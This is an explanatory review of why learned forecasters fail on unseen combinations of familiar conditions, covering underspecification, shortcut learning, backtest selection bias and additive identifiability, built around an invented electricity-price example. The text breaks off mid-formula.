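# Out-of-distribution generalization of learned forecasters

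## Forecasters, regimes and unseen combinations

A learned forecaster is a model fit to past data to predict future values of a series of measurements, such as electricity prices, monthly sales or the airflow around a wing. Out-of-distribution generalization means staying accurate on data that differ systematically from the data used for fitting. Learned forecasters often fail at this, and one form of the failure, which has its own literature, involves new combinations of familiar conditions. For example, a forecaster can be accurate on days of high electricity demand and on days of strong wind, but go badly wrong on the first day that has both. Research on the subject tries to explain why this happens, when it can be avoided, and which designs help.

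### What goes in, what comes out, and how to score it

*Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models* (Potosnak, Challu et al., 2025) writes a forecaster as a function that maps a window of past values to the next h values, where h is the forecast horizon. A price forecaster, for example, might take the last 168 hours of prices and return the next 24. Many forecasters also use related series or information known in advance, such as holidays. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) covers all these inputs with one formula, ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ). Here t is the forecast origin (the last moment with known data), X(t) is everything available at that moment, and θ is the set of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

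Training cuts one long series into many small examples by sliding the window along an hour at a time. Each position pairs 168 hours of input with the 24 hours that followed, so a year of hourly data, with 8,760 values, yields 8,569 pairs. Neighboring pairs share nearly all their values, so they provide much less evidence than 8,569 independent pairs would. An optimizer then adjusts θ until the predictions are close, on average, to the actual values.

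The usual measure of "close" is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between outcome and forecast:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Suppose the true price is 70 euros on four occasions and the forecasts are 72, 68, 70 and 60. The squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 100, and their mean is 27. The single miss of 10 euros accounts for nearly all of that, whereas the mean absolute error, 3.5, gives it no extra weight. Minimizing mean squared error also leads to forecasting the average outcome. If the same input preceded a price of 40 half the time and 100 half the time, the best forecast by this measure is 70, a price that never occurred. The best forecast for a given input therefore depends on the mix of situations behind it, and a new mix can mean that forecast is no longer the best, even when every situation is familiar.

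A backtest trains the forecaster on earlier data and scores it on a later stretch of the same history. The simplest version uses one fixed forecast origin. In the rolling version, the researcher trains up to an origin, forecasts the horizon, moves the origin forward by a fixed step and repeats, then averages the errors over all rounds. The training window either grows with each round or stays the same length. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses a rolling origin. Rolling the origin tests the forecaster on more seasons and price levels than a single origin can. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it also risks leaks, because the test data of one round become training data in the next, and a careless setup can let later values into earlier training. They also insist on a comparison with the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. No forecast beats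 the naive one on a random walk, a series that moves by unpredictable steps from its current value.

If the statistical properties of a series stay the same over time, its earlier and later parts come from one distribution, and the backtest measures in-distribution error, which is error on new data from the training conditions. Out-of-distribution error is error on data from other conditions. A backtest may include some of those conditions if the later years happen to differ, but the evaluator does not choose which ones.

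### Nine regimes on a power grid

Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, uses an example that will serve throughout. The hourly price of electricity for the next day depends on how much power consumers want, on how much wind and solar plants supply, and on what it costs fuel-burning power stations to cover the rest. Demand and renewable supply are factors, meaning underlying properties that shape the data. A regime is the data produced while the factors, and the rule that combines them, stay at one setting. (Econometricians have long used the word in a related way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe threshold models, in which an observed variable determines the regime, and Markov-switching models, in which the regime is hidden.)

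In this example, each factor has three levels, and the price is 2 euros per megawatt-hour for every gigawatt that the fuel-burning stations have to supply. The numbers are invented and the rule is simplified, since real prices rise more steeply as those stations near their capacity. Each cell of the table represents one regime and shows its price in euros and whether the training history includes it.

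| | Renewables low (5 GW) | Renewables medium (20 GW) | Renewables high (35 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand low (40 GW)** | 70, unseen | 40, seen | 10, seen |
| **Demand medium (55 GW)** | 100, seen | 70, seen | 40, unseen |
| **Demand high (70 GW)** | 130, seen | 100, unseen | 70, unseen |

In this history, strong wind and sun came on days when people used little power, and high demand came on still winter evenings. The training data includes every level of both factors but lacks four of their nine pairings.

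Forecasting is easiest when new data come from a cell seen in training. For example, another windless winter evening with 70 GW of demand and 5 GW of renewables differs from earlier ones only in its noise.

A windy winter evening with 70 GW of demand and 35 GW of renewables is an unseen combination. Each factor's value appeared in training, but these values never appeared together. The correct price, 70 euros, also appeared in training. A forecaster that predicts 130 euros whenever demand is high was right every time in training, but its forecast is now 60 euros too high, which adds 3,600 to the sum of squared errors.

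Extrapolation is prediction where at least one factor lies outside its training range. If new wind farms pushed renewable supply to 50 GW, the invented rule would give a price of minus 20 euros at low demand, but nothing in the training data shows whether the market behaves that way once renewables exceed demand. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a steadily rising series, on which machine-learning models fitted to the raw values had very limited ability to predict values above their training range.

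The rule itself can also change. A new charge on emissions raises the cost from 2 euros to 3 for each gigawatt from fuel-burning stations. The medium-medium cell rises from 70 euros to 105, although neither factor has changed. More data from before the charge would not have helped the forecaster predict this.

Real factors vary continuously, so how finely the grid divides them is partly a choice. If demand and supply are divided into one-megawatt steps, almost every hour is a new combination. For real data, it is more useful to ask whether a test point falls in a region that the training data leave empty than whether it exactly matches an earlier hour.

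### The usual names, and a formal test

The general literature sorts these cases differently. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the forecaster's inputs, P(X), while the relation between the inputs and the outcome Y, P(Y | X), stays fixed. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists seasonal fluctuations and new operating conditions as everyday causes of covariate shift, and outside interventions as a cause of concept shift. It also lists sensor replacement under covariate shift, which seems to understate the change, because if a new meter reads 10 percent high, the same reading now goes with a different outcome.

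For a forecaster whose inputs include demand and renewable supply, the windy winter evening and the 50 GW wind fleet are both covariate shifts, and the emissions charge is a concept shift. The term "covariate shift" therefore covers two problems of very different difficulty. It also covers a third, milder problem, in which the five seen cells recur in new proportions.

Whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift also depends on the forecaster's inputs. Suppose a forecaster receives only past prices. In training, a price of 70 always meant medium demand and medium renewables, so if the wind then dropped to its low level, the price went to 100. On the windy winter evening the price is also 70, but when the wind drops it goes to 130. The market's rule has not changed, but the same input is now followed by a different price, so this forecaster faces concept shift where the better-informed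 one faced covariate shift.

"Compositional shift" is a narrower term that fits the unseen combination better. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses it for cases where some combinations of attributes are completely absent from training but present in the test. Xue uses "compositional regime shift" more broadly, for cases where each component stays within its historical range but either the correlations among components or the limits built into the combining rule change. Xue's definition covers both the windy evening and some changes to the rule. It is useful to separate them because a forecaster with the right rule can handle the windy evening but fails when the rule changes.

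Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give the formal version. Let G be the list of factors that matter for the task. The support of a distribution over G is the set of combinations that can occur under it. A test is compositional when

supp P_train(G) ∩ supp P_test(G) = ∅

and the rules that turn factors into observations and outcomes are the same in training and test. In the table, this means fitting on the five seen cells and scoring on the other four. Taken literally, the formula would also admit a test at 50 GW of renewables, since that combination is missing from training as well. The phrase "unknown combinations of known concepts", from their informal description, supplies the missing condition: each level must occur somewhere in training.

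With more than two factors, some unseen combinations are closer to the training data than others. If the price of gas is added as a third factor, a test combination might match its nearest training neighbor on two factors or on only one. When two match, a model can succeed without separating all its factors. For example, it can store demand and gas price as a single unit, provided that pair of values appeared in training. This doesn't work when only one factor matches. Camposampiero and colleagues vary this overlap in their test. They trained more than 5,000 image models across the range. Almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, none generalized properly to factor values absent from training, and between these extremes accuracy mostly rose with the overlap. A score on unseen combinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much they overlap with the training data.

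### Where the question comes from

Economists first met this problem when evaluating policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized the use of large forecasting models to compare untried policies. Those models treated the equations describing people's behavior as fixed, but Lucas argued that people act partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they should expect.

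Lucas illustrated this with inflation. Suppose firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected. Over years in which inflation averages 2 percent, and everyone knows it, a year of 5 percent brings extra output. An economist who fits a model to those years finds a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 5 percent permanently, firms come to expect 5 percent and the extra output disappears. Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well in the short term, and he thought his argument "of only occasional significance" there, but he held that such success is no evidence about what a new policy would do.

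Researchers still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch's 2005 finding that the critique had modest importance for models of monetary policy with Lindé's 2001 argument that the standard test could not detect the effect in small samples.

In the terms used above, Lucas described a change of rule. A model built from the right parts can treat this as an unseen combination, so the critique belongs to the history of both problems. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies this idea to learned models of an economy. If a model has learned how the economy responds to a policy action separately from the rule that picks the action, its predictions remain correct when a new rule is substituted. A model fitted to the two together becomes biased as soon as the rule changes. Likewise,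 a price forecaster with fuel cost as a separate part could replace the 2 with a 3 when the emissions charge arrives. Both examples assume that the remaining parts stay the same when the policy changes, which Lucas doubted was true of the models of his day.

Machine learning came to the question through images. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, retell a well-known example: in a set of photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background, and it fails on a cow in the desert. Such a pattern, which predicts well in training but is no part of the rule that generates the data, is a shortcut. The field called domain generalization trains on several domains (roughly, regimes) and looks for the predictor f whose worst error over all domains d, including new ones, is smallest:

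min over f of max over d of R_d(f)

where R_d(f) is the expected loss in domain d. Without some limit on what the new domains may be, the problem is hopeless and random guessing is the best policy. The usual limit is to assume that some features keep the same relation to the outcome everywhere.

*WOODS* extended this program to time series with ten benchmarks. One of them is a forecasting task, Australian electricity demand, with months and holidays as the domains. A forecaster trained in the ordinary way had a root mean squared error of 232 in distribution and 397 out of distribution.

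Research on domain generalization usually doesn't break a domain into factors. The interest in factors came from work on compositional generalization in language and vision. In a language example from Potosnak and colleagues, a model trained on "John's friend is Jane" and "Jane is from NYC" is asked where John's friend is from. In vision, a model trained on yellow apples and green bananas has to recognize a green apple. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) applies the idea to forecasting by translating series into strings of symbols, so that methods made for language can be used. Potosnak and colleagues apply it more directly, by training forecasters on single sine and cosine waves and testing them on sums of such waves.

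The newest forecasters include time-series foundation models, large models that developers pretrain on many series from many fields and that users then apply to a new series without retraining. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families. Google's TimesFM-3, introduced in August (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*), has 330 million parameters, and the largest model in Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) has 209 million. TimesFM-3's training data include more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. Nobody can simply read off which cells of the table a training set of that size fills, so researchers have to investigate whether a combination is unseen.

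## Why a good historical fit leaves the rule undetermined

In the five seen cells, which make up the invented price history, demand (D) and renewable supply (R) mostly move in opposite directions. Their correlation is −0.79 if the five cells are equally common, but +0.64 in the four unseen cells. The true price in euros is 2D − 2R, with D and R in gigawatts. A wrong rule, 3D − R − 69, gives demand too much weight and renewables too little. It misses by only 6 or 9 euros on the seen cells, for a mean squared error of 54. On the unseen cells its mean squared error is 688.5, and it predicts 106 euros instead of 70 for the windy winter evening.

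The wrong rule does well in training because its two mistakes cancel. When demand rises by 15 GW, the rule adds 15 euros too much. Renewable output usually falls by a similar amount at the same time, and the rule adds 15 euros too little for that fall. A neural network has even more freedom, since it can reproduce all five training prices exactly and still predict any price in the other four cells.

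### The error that history hides

Xue gives the general form of this problem for two factors. Suppose the outcome is

y = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ε

where m₁ and m₂ are the factors, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, and ε is noise unrelated to either. A forecaster has the right form, but its weights are off by d₁ and d₂. Its forecast then misses the outcome by d₁m₁ + d₂m₂ − ε. To get the mean squared error, square this and take the average. The squares of m₁ and m₂ average 1, their product averages ρ (the correlation between them), and the noise adds its own variance, which no forecaster can remove. What remains is the excess error:

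excess = d₁² + d₂² + 2ρd₁d₂

Suppose a forecaster's first weight is 0.5 too high and its second is 0.5 too low. If the factors have a correlation of 0.95, the excess error is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.475 = 0.025, which is easy to miss in noisy data. If the correlation changes to −0.75 while the rule and the forecaster stay the same, the excess error rises to 0.875, which is 35 times as much.

The formula can also be written as

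excess = ((1 + ρ)/2)(d₁ + d₂)² + ((1 − ρ)/2)(d₁ − d₂)²

At ρ = 0.95 the two coefficients are 0.975 and 0.025, so an error in the sum of the weights adds 39 times as much to the training loss as an equal error in their difference. At ρ = −0.75 the coefficients are 0.125 and 0.875, and an error in the difference adds seven times as much to the loss as an equal error in the sum.

More history helps, but slowly. As long as ρ is below 1, the true weights have the lowest expected error, so a forecaster with exactly this two-weight form would learn them given enough data. But estimating the difference between the weights as precisely as their sum would take about 39 times as many independent observations, and neighboring hours are far from independent. If the factors were perfectly correlated, no amount of data would determine the difference.

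D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good in-distribution error. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.1 per day fits a transmission rate of 0.2 and a recovery rate of 0.1 as well as it fits rates of 0.6 and 0.5. In the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15 percent with the first pair and about 1.5 percent with the second. In the paper's simulation, the predicted peak depended on the arbitrary starting value of the fitting procedure.

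D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real data with collinear inputs. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that they are nearly interchangeable as predictors. They built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different choice among such variants. The models had similar errors on new British patients, but their errors on non-British patients varied widely. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so the British results were little help in choosing a model for other patients.

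### German power prices from 2012 to 2017

Xue looked for the same pattern in 52,416 hours of German day-ahead electricity prices. In the early years, demand and renewable output kept stable seasonal proportions, and the correlation between a price and the price 24 hours earlier was 0.703 in the validation data. Then wind and solar output grew, and this correlation fell to 0.511.

The link between price and net load was much more stable. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output, the amount that fuel-burning stations have to supply. Xue correlated the 24-hour change in net load with the change in price over the same 24 hours. The correlation was 0.759 in the training data, 0.810 in the validation data, 0.786 in the later test data and 0.791 in a period of high renewable output.

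With prices rescaled to variance one in each period, the best linear forecast from yesterday's price alone has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.703², or 0.51, in the earlier data. If the forecaster keeps its weight of 0.703 after the correlation drops, its error rises to 0.78. Refitting the weight only lowers this to 0.74, because most of the increase comes from yesterday's price having become less informative. To reduce the error further, the forecaster needs another input, such as net load.

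There are two reasons for caution about the German figures. The stable correlation shows that price and net load moved together about as tightly as before, but the price change per gigawatt could still have been very different. It is also unclear how much of the shift consists of unseen combinations. Average renewable output went from 0.48 standard deviations below the reference mean to 2.46 above it, so some of those hours may well require extrapolation instead. Xue does not explain how the high-renewable period was selected.

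### Why training settles on shortcuts

When many rules fit about equally well, training often favors shortcuts, for two main reasons.

Some shortcuts do lower the training error. Suppose an electricity price is the sum of a part explained by known factors and an unpredictable part with variance 1, caused by things like power station outages. A forecaster that uses the known factors perfectly has a mean squared error of 1. Now add a broker's early quote, which equals the final price plus its own error, also with variance 1. The quote doesn't cause the price, but it contains information about the outages. The best forecaster gives the quote a weight of one half, which cuts the mean squared error to 0.5. If the broker later becomes careless and the variance of the quote's error rises to 9, the same forecaster's error rises to 2.5, compared with 1 if it had never used the quote. *ID and OOD Performance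 Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result: adding such a feature to a linear model can lower the in-distribution error while raising the out-of-distribution error.

Time series offer many such shortcuts because the noise in one period often has its own patterns, such as errors that persist from one day to the next. Xue argues that a flexible network fits these patterns along with the real rule, so it can beat a forecaster restricted to the real rule when both are tested on any validation data from the same period.

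The second reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns over complex ones. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that when each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half is enough to identify the class, networks use only the digit. Ignoring the photograph does not raise their training error. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that even when several cues were equally valid, networks relied on them in a fairly consistent order of preference, with color ahead of orientation, for example. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that even linear classifiers trained by gradient descent use spurious features on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed without those features.

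Long training may strengthen the preference. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that, in small networks, it can become extreme as the training loss approaches zero. It is less clear how far designers can control it. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* found that changing the architecture, the training settings or the random seed had no effect. But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) showed that changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, can steer networks toward either half of the digit-and-photograph images. This reduced shortcut learning but did not eliminate it.

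Time-series foundation models often take the shortcut of repeating parts of their input window, as Zhang (2025) found in *Context parroting*. Copying is often a good strategy, since a simple program that only copies scored higher than leading foundation models on chaotic systems, turbulence and electrocardiograms. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows how copying can fail for one such model, Chronos. Chronos forecasts a plain sine wave correctly by matching the latest stretch to an earlier one and copying what came next. This method fails on a wave that first grows and later shrinks. The last small waves resemble the first small waves, which were followed by larger ones, so copying predicts growth while the wave is shrinking. With the growing part removed from the input, Chronos had nothing misleading to copy and followed the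 decline to some extent.

A forecaster can also fail to use helpful inputs that it is given. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, gave five foundation models a target series that repeated a second series 8 or 16 steps later. The history of the second series therefore contained every value the models had to forecast. Chronos-2 forecast much better with the second series, while the other four models, including TimesFM-3, did about as well with it as without it. A simple linear regression fitted to the same window predicted the target almost perfectly. A price forecaster that relies on past prices and ignores net load may have the same weakness, even if it could have learned a better rule from its training data.

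According to D'Amour and colleagues, every well-trained model will use a shortcut that lowers the training error, so retraining will reproduce the flaw. But when several rules fit the training data equally well, models that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently on shifted data. Retraining a forecaster several times and comparing its forecasts on unusual inputs can therefore reveal an undetermined rule. Agreement between the runs doesn't prove that the rule is right, since they may all use the same shortcut.

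### Picking the winner of a backtest

Researchers rarely train just one forecaster. They usually try many and keep the one with the lowest backtest error. Each score is partly luck, and the winner has usually had some of the good kind. Xue estimates that this makes the winner's error look too low by an amount on the order of

σ √(2 ln M / T)

where M is the number of candidates, σ measures how much the validation error varies, and T is the effective number of independent test windows. With 96 candidates and 100 independent windows, this comes to about 0.3σ.

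The winning forecaster can still be a good choice even if its score is inflated. But Xue also argues that forecasters with large offsetting errors in their weights have scores that vary more across short stretches of history. They are therefore more likely to score very well by chance, and a wide search is more likely to pick one of them.

Xue tested this with 96 model configurations on each of two datasets. The models came from four families: a linear model (DLinear), a plain neural network (ResidualMLP) and two transformers (PatchTST and iTransformer). The configurations also differed in input window length, use of related series, normalization, size and other settings. One dataset was the German price history. The other was a synthetic series of 14,400 steps, built from daily and seasonal cycles, a rule for dispatching supply and a saturation limit. In the shifted part of the synthetic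 data, the cycles that had moved together no longer did.

On the synthetic data, the rank correlation between validation error and error after the shift was 0.077, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model with the lowest validation error, a ResidualMLP, had a mean squared error of 0.0375 on the historical data and 0.633 after the shift. A small PatchTST had a historical error of 0.0446, about 19 percent higher, but its error after the shift was 0.262.

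Some searching did reduce the error after the shift. Xue drew random subsets of the candidates, picked the validation winner of each and averaged the winners' shifted errors. The average fell from 0.760 with a single random candidate to 0.606 with 16, because the search had weeded out forecasters that fit nothing well. With all 96 candidates, the shifted error was 0.633. This increase is weak evidence that more searching does harm, since it is small and the 0.633 comes from a single winning forecaster. There is stronger evidence that going from 16 candidates to 96 kept lowering the historical error without improving the shifted error.

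The backtest was more useful on the German data, where it separated forecasters given demand and renewable output from those given only past prices. Some rankings still reversed. One iTransformer beat ResidualMLP on historical data but lost to it after the shift. The winner of the full search had an error of 0.399 after the shift, more than twice the 0.177 of Xue's model, whose parts are specified in advance.

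A second experiment points in both directions too. Xue searched 120 candidate rules, built from past prices, related series and the hour of the day, and compared the validation winner with PatchTST:

| | Historical error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic data:** PatchTST | 0.044 | 0.283 |
| **Synthetic data:** selected rule | 0.020 | 0.611 |
| **German prices:** PatchTST | 0.298 | 0.417 |
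| **German prices:** selected rule | 0.116 | 0.210 |

On the synthetic series, the forecaster with the better historical fit did worse after the shift, but on real German market prices it did much better. The synthetic shift was designed to break the link between the factors, so it tested this weakness more harshly than the German market did.

### When a better fit carries over

Outside forecasting, much evidence shows that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for classifying images, and scored each on familiar and shifted data. When the two scores were plotted against each other on a scale stretched near 0 and 100 percent, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.5 percent of the variation for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small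 photographs, and a new test set collected in the same way. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4 percent. Decades-old methods fell on the same line as modern networks, and training on more data moved models along the line rather than above it.

Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of when to expect this. In a simple model with normally distributed data, the line appears if the shift multiplies all the variances and covariances of the inputs by the same number, but it may not appear if the shift changes their proportions. They tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. The line explained 93 percent of the variation when the noise had the same covariance as the images, and 44 percent when the noise was spread evenly over all pixels.

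The two-factor formula leads to much the same condition. If both factors vary twice as widely but keep the same correlation, every forecaster's excess error quadruples and the ranking stays the same. If the correlation changes, mistakes that added little error in training can add much more, and the ranking can reverse. For a price forecaster, a backtest should be a decent guide to a year in which demand and wind are both more volatile but related as before, but it is a poor guide to a year in which windy days start to coincide with high demand.

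*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) compared six or seven traffic forecasters on three sets of road sensors under nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends or from rush hour to quieter hours. It used Kendall's τ to compare the forecasters' rankings before and after each shift; τ is 1 when the order stays the same and −1 when it reverses. The order changed little or not at all in eight of the nine cases, with τ between 0.87 and 1. On San Diego weekends, however, τ was 0.33, and a simple historical average beat both foundation models in the study, Chronos-2 and TimesFM.

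For some shifts there is no clear line. Miller and colleagues found none when models had to detect tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital. Accuracy there varied widely at every level of accuracy at familiar hospitals. Models with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals, for example, ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new one. Such scatter is expected when several patterns predict well in training but not all of them hold elsewhere. In Xue's synthetic search, the backtest similarly helped weed out the poorest forecasters but did not show which of the others would survive the shift.

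A falling line, where better in-distribution accuracy goes with worse out-of-distribution accuracy, requires a shortcut that becomes misleading after the shift. Teney and colleagues found such lines in the same tissue slides. They retrained the last layer of ten networks many times, with different seeds and lengths of training. Within a single network, changing the length of training often traded accuracy at familiar hospitals for accuracy at the new one. This trade-off was no longer visible when they pooled the networks and kept only one length of training, as earlier studies had in effect done. They found falling lines to some extent in four of five other datasets.

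Fitting noise can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, models that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate out of distribution. When the researchers corrupted many of the labels and trained until the models memorized them all, this relation reversed. Models that stopped short of memorizing the labels still showed a weak positive relation. In a simpler simulation, more data made the problem worse because it added wrong labels to memorize. These were classification tasks, but forecasting data are noisy as well, so near-zero training error should be a warning sign there too.

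Higher in-distribution accuracy may predict lower out-of-distribution accuracy more often than the benchmarks suggest. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks never change the misleading patterns in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that averages can also hide the problem. They searched standard test sets for groups of examples that showed this inverse relationship, and some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because they looked specifically for such groups, their results show that the failures exist, but not how often a user would run into them.

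The traffic study is a counterexample to Teney and colleagues' informal suggestion that rising lines go with small shifts and falling lines with larger ones, at least when size is measured in the usual ways. By those measures, the San Diego weekends were the mildest of the three shifts in the study's dataset, yet they raised Chronos-2's error by 29 percent. The move to quieter hours was the largest shift, and the error fell by a third. Bishi and colleagues explain that these foundation models rescale every input window, so a change in the overall level or spread of traffic barely affects them, although it dominates the measured distance. Comparing the rescaled data did not predict the failures either.

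They also tested whether the weekend failure came from too little data by training Graph WaveNet, a network designed for road sensors, on two training sets of the same size. Its average error on weekends was 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes when trained only on weekdays and 15.4 when trained on a random mix that included weekends.

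## When unseen combinations can be predicted

A forecaster can sometimes work out the price for a combination it has never seen, if it makes the right assumption about how the factors combine. The simplest assumption is that their effects add up:

y(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)

Here a is the level of demand, numbered from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and b is the level of renewable supply, numbered from 1 (high) to 3 (low). The functions f and g can each take any three values. The invented market fits this form, since its price is 2D − 2R. With this numbering, the five seen prices form a staircase:

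| | b = 1 (35 GW) | b = 2 (20 GW) | b = 3 (5 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 1 (40 GW)** | 10 | 40 | ? |
| **a = 2 (55 GW)** | ? | 70 | 100 |
| **a = 3 (70 GW)** | ? | ? | 130 |

The windy winter evening is the bottom left cell, y(3,1).

### Three cells are too few, five are enough

Suppose the history contained only the diagonal prices of 10, 70 and 130 euros. One additive rule that fits them attributes the whole price to demand, with f = (10, 70, 130) and g = 0, and predicts 130 euros for the windy winter evening. Another attributes the whole price to renewables and predicts 10 euros. Any other prediction is also possible, because f(3) can take any value as long as g(3) makes up the difference. The same is true of the other five empty cells. The diagonal prices determine the sum of each pair of mirrored cells (y(3,1) and y(1,3) must add up to 140, for example), but not the price in any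 single empty cell.

The two extra cells of the staircase link the diagonal cells together. For example, y(1,1) and y(1,2) share a demand level, so the 30 euros between them must come from renewables alone. Going down the staircase in this way gives

y(3,1) = y(3,3) − y(2,3) + y(2,2) − y(1,2) + y(1,1) = 130 − 100 + 70 − 40 + 10 = 70

which is the true price. The formula works because every term except f(3) and g(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Shorter chains of three cells give the other missing prices: 100 for y(3,2), 40 for y(2,1) and 70 for y(1,3).

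Errors in the seen prices carry through the same chain to the prediction. The wrong rule from the previous section, 3D − R − 69, is also additive. Its errors on the five seen cells are +6, −9, +6, −9 and +6 euros. The formula alternately adds and subtracts them, so they add up to 36 euros, the amount by which that rule overprices the windy winter evening. Independent errors would distort the prediction less, but its variance would still be five times that of a single price.

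*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the general condition. It can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each level of each factor and a line between two dots if that combination occurs in training. If the graph is in one piece, the data determine an additive rule everywhere. If it is in two pieces, adding 10 to every f in one piece and subtracting 10 from every g in the same piece leaves all training prices unchanged but changes the prices for combinations across the two pieces.

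Their theorem also limits how much errors can grow. If τ is the largest factor by which the mean squared difference between two additive rules can increase from training to test, then

τ ≤ (2/λ₂) × max(Q/P)

The number λ₂ measures how well connected the drawing is, and is zero when the drawing is in separate pieces. The last term is the largest ratio between how common a single level is in the test (Q) and how common it is in training (P). For the price table, when all seen cells are equally common and all unseen cells are equally common, λ₂ is 0.19 and the largest ratio is 2.5, so the bound is about 26. The table is small enough to calculate the true maximum directly, and it is about 13.6. The wrong rule's error grew by a factor of 12.75, so the rule was close to the worst possible additive rule.

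Dong and Ma prove a similar bound for continuous factors. If two factors are normally distributed with correlation ρ in training, and each has the same marginal distribution in the test, then τ is at most 2/(1 − |ρ|). At a correlation of 0.95 this bound is 40, not far above the 35-fold increase in the earlier example with two weights. Letting f and g be arbitrary curves instead of straight lines therefore can't make the increase much larger.

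### Interactions

Suppose that when demand and wind are both high, power lines overload and the grid operator has to pay for extra generation near the cities. This raises the price on the windy winter evening by 30 euros, to 100, but the five seen prices are unchanged, so the chain still predicts 70. More data from the seen cells would not reveal the surcharge. If interactions can take any form, the forecaster needs an observation from every cell.

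The chain also fails when the price rule has a threshold. Suppose the price rises by 2 euros for each gigawatt the fuel-burning stations supply up to 50, and by 4 euros for each one beyond that. The calm, high-demand cell rises from 130 to 160 euros, and the chain now predicts 100 for the windy winter evening. The true price is still 70, because the stations only have to supply 35 GW. This time the history contains the answer, because the stations also supplied 35 GW on the medium-medium day, at a price of 70. A forecaster built to use only net load could predict the price from that day. Whether the data determine the price of an unseen combination therefore depends on what assumptions about the price rule are built into the forecaster.

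Small departures from additivity matter too. Dong and Ma's upper bound on the error is 8τ + 4 times the error of the best additive approximation, and this factor is more than 100 for the price table. This is a worst case, but approximate additivity guarantees little about accuracy when the seen cells form a long chain.

Some interactions follow a pattern that lets a forecaster predict unseen combinations. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) studies rules in which each level of each factor has its own vector and the expected outcome is the inner product of the two vectors. When each vector has a single entry, this is ordinary multiplication, such as fuel cost times net load. Suppose that at a fuel cost of 2 euros per gigawatt, past prices were 40 euros for a net load of 20 GW and 70 euros for 35 GW, and that at a cost of 3 the only past price was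 60 euros, for 20 GW. The forecaster can then predict the price for 35 GW at a cost of 3 as 60 × 70 / 40 = 105 euros, which matches 3 × 35. The additive formula would give 60 + 70 − 40 = 90 euros.

Longer vectors allow richer interactions but require more data. An additive rule is a special case with vectors of length two, (f(a), 1) and (1, g(b)). A forecaster that assumes length two but not additivity generally needs eight of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 table to predict the ninth. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues require the block of the table that combines familiar levels to have the same rank as the whole table, so that it already contains all the variation that matters in the unseen combinations.

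### When the forecaster knows how the parts combine

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow many other ways of combining factors, as long as the model's designer knows which one applies. They write the rule as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

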